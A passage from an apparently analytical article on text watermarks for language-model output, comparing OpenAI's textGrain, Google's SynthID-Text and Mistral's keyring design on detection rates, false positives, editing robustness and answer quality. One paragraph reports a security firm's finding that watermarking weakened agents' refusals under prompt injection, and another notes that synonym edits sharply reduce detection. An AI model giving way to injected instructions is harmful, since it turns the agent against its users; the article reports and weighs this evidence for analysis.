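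Unlike Gumbel-max, textGrain leaves the choice of word partly random even when the key is fixed. Its designers set an entropy budget, which limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy. If the watermark shifts the probabilities to 70% and 30%, 0.88 bits remain, so it has used 0.12 bits, while Gumbel-max would use the whole bit.

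This should help users who press retry. In Li's example, two answers that reach the same point under the same key continue with the same word

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of the time. The rate is 50% without a watermark, 97% with a thirty-round SynthID-Text tournament and 100% with Gumbel-max. The gain comes at the expense of detection. If every word in a text were such a choice, a detector that counts the favoured words would need about 100 words to reach an average z of 4. The usual detector for Gumbel-max would need 64. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) likewise concludes that textGrain makes detection harder. Li chose the 70% to illustrate the principle, so ChatGPT's answers may keep more or less variety than this.

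At a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on psychology. Detection rates were "substantially lower" on mathematics, where the wording is less flexible. Even on a favourable subject, the detector therefore misses about one in five passages just over the Code's threshold.

Detection rates at stricter thresholds can be roughly estimated. If the detector's scores follow a bell curve, a detection rate of 80% at 1% false positives corresponds to an average z-score of about 3.2, and a rate of 95% to about 4.0.

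| False positive rate | 200 tokens detected | 400 tokens detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (OpenAI's figures) | 80% | 95% |
| 0.1% (estimate) | 53% | 81% |
| 0.003%, or z = 4 (estimate) | 20% | 49% |

The second row shows what a shared service with ten detectors might achieve, and the third is closer to what a university would need before accusing students. Even the 1% is only a target. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) examines whether the false positive rates of seven text watermarks, including textGrain, are statistically valid. OpenAI's detector isn't public, so the researchers had to rebuild it from the technical report.

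Editing quickly weakens the watermark. In another of OpenAI's tests, the detector caught 92% of unedited 400-token passages. 樊's article reports that this fell to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. The drop is steep because each new word can also spoil the watermark's evidence in the words just after it.

Robustness is one of the law's four requirements, and here a demand for better detection would conflict with quality. By the same rough calculation, the detector would need about 2.7 times as much evidence per word to catch 92% of those passages after a quarter of the words had changed. In Li's example, the key shifts each word's probability by 20 percentage points. A shift 2.7 times as large would be 54 points, but a probability that starts at 50% can't move by more than 50. Without a larger shift, the detector would need nearly 3,000 tokens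 of edited text. Requiring robustness in short passages would therefore mean requiring either a watermark that distorts the model's probabilities or a different method of marking.

OpenAI tested the watermark's effect on quality with its flagship model, Astra, and according to 樊 found no practically meaningful decline on several established benchmarks. This fits the theory, since textGrain preserves each word's probability on average over keys. The finding still allows for a small decline, and how reassuring it is depends on how small a loss the tests could have detected. Benchmarks of this kind also score one answer at a time, so they wouldn't measure the variety that the entropy budget is meant to protect.

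Rijo reports that in OpenAI's own comparisons textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods, including SynthID-Text, but that the company's documents give no figures for these comparisons. In October OpenAI promised to add details to its technical report within weeks and to release the software as open source. Other researchers could then run textGrain on open models and repeat the medical and factual tests with it.

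### Do the published harms carry over?

OpenAI's detection rates are lower than the 99% that Rieff and colleagues aimed for, but detection also depends on passage length. If the trend from 200 to 400 tokens continued, OpenAI's detector would catch 99% of psychology passages at roughly 600 tokens without a stronger watermark. The medical researchers couldn't rely on longer answers, so they strengthened the watermark.

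On Phi-4, confident errors rose steeply only when SynthID-Text used more than two candidates per match. That rise isn't evidence about Gemini, which uses two. It isn't evidence about textGrain either, because OpenAI appears to have kept to its entropy budget and accepted poor detection on mathematics.

For Claude, the answer depends on how many candidates the watermark uses per match, which Anthropic hasn't published. If it uses two, as Anthropic's description implies, the same reasoning applies. If it used more to improve detection on text from a very confident model, the medical results would become relevant.

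The losses measured with KGW do not apply to the three companies' watermarks, since none of the companies describes its watermark as a bonus for green words. A business that adds a green-list watermark to an open model would face those losses.

Some effects, including the loss of variety between answers and repeated errors in agents' tool calls, depend on keeping one key. Google and Anthropic have the same reason to keep theirs as the researchers did, so these effects may also occur in their deployed watermarks.

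In *The Provenance Tax*, Lasso Security tested how SynthID-Text affects agents, using six models. The company found that the watermark changed how often tool calls were correct and weakened the models' refusals under prompt injection, an attack that hides hostile instructions in text the agent reads. On some models, the watermark changed the agent's behaviour more than changing the temperature did.

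Lasso sells security products for AI agents, so it has an interest in finding such problems. Changed behaviour also includes calls that went from wrong to right, so it is a poor measure of harm. Weaker refusals are more worrying, because that change goes in one direction. An unlucky key could explain the weaker refusals even with two candidates per match, and only repeating the test with several keys would show whether it does.

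Mistral's new design is meant to reduce the influence of any one key. It uses Gumbel-max, but the software holds several sets of keys and picks one set at random for each request, according to Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*. With 16 sets, two requests use the same set only about 6% of the time, so a retry usually gets new keyed numbers. Each word's probability, averaged over keys, is still exactly what it would be without the watermark.

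Mistral reports detection rates of 91% to 95% on passages of 256 tokens at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When it compared watermarks that reduced variety by the same amount, its own was detected more often than SynthID-Text, textGrain and a newer version of TextSeal. It found no significant difference in quality or on tests of agents. Mistral and OpenAI each rate their own design at or near the top, so an independent comparison would be better evidence than either company's results. But if Mistral's figures are right, a provider can reach high detection rates on passages not much longer than the Code's threshold without changing the average probability of any word. Regulators could then expect better detection as such methods spread, because Article 50(2) refers to the state of the art, and providers could meet that expectation without distortionary watermarks.

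Independent researchers can apply for access to Anthropic's detector, so they may also be able to find out how strong Claude's watermark is. They could run the detector on human-written text to measure its false positive rate, then on Claude's answers of different lengths to see how quickly evidence of the watermark accumulates. They could then run SynthID-Text on an open model whose text is similarly predictable and look for the number of candidates per match that gives the same result.
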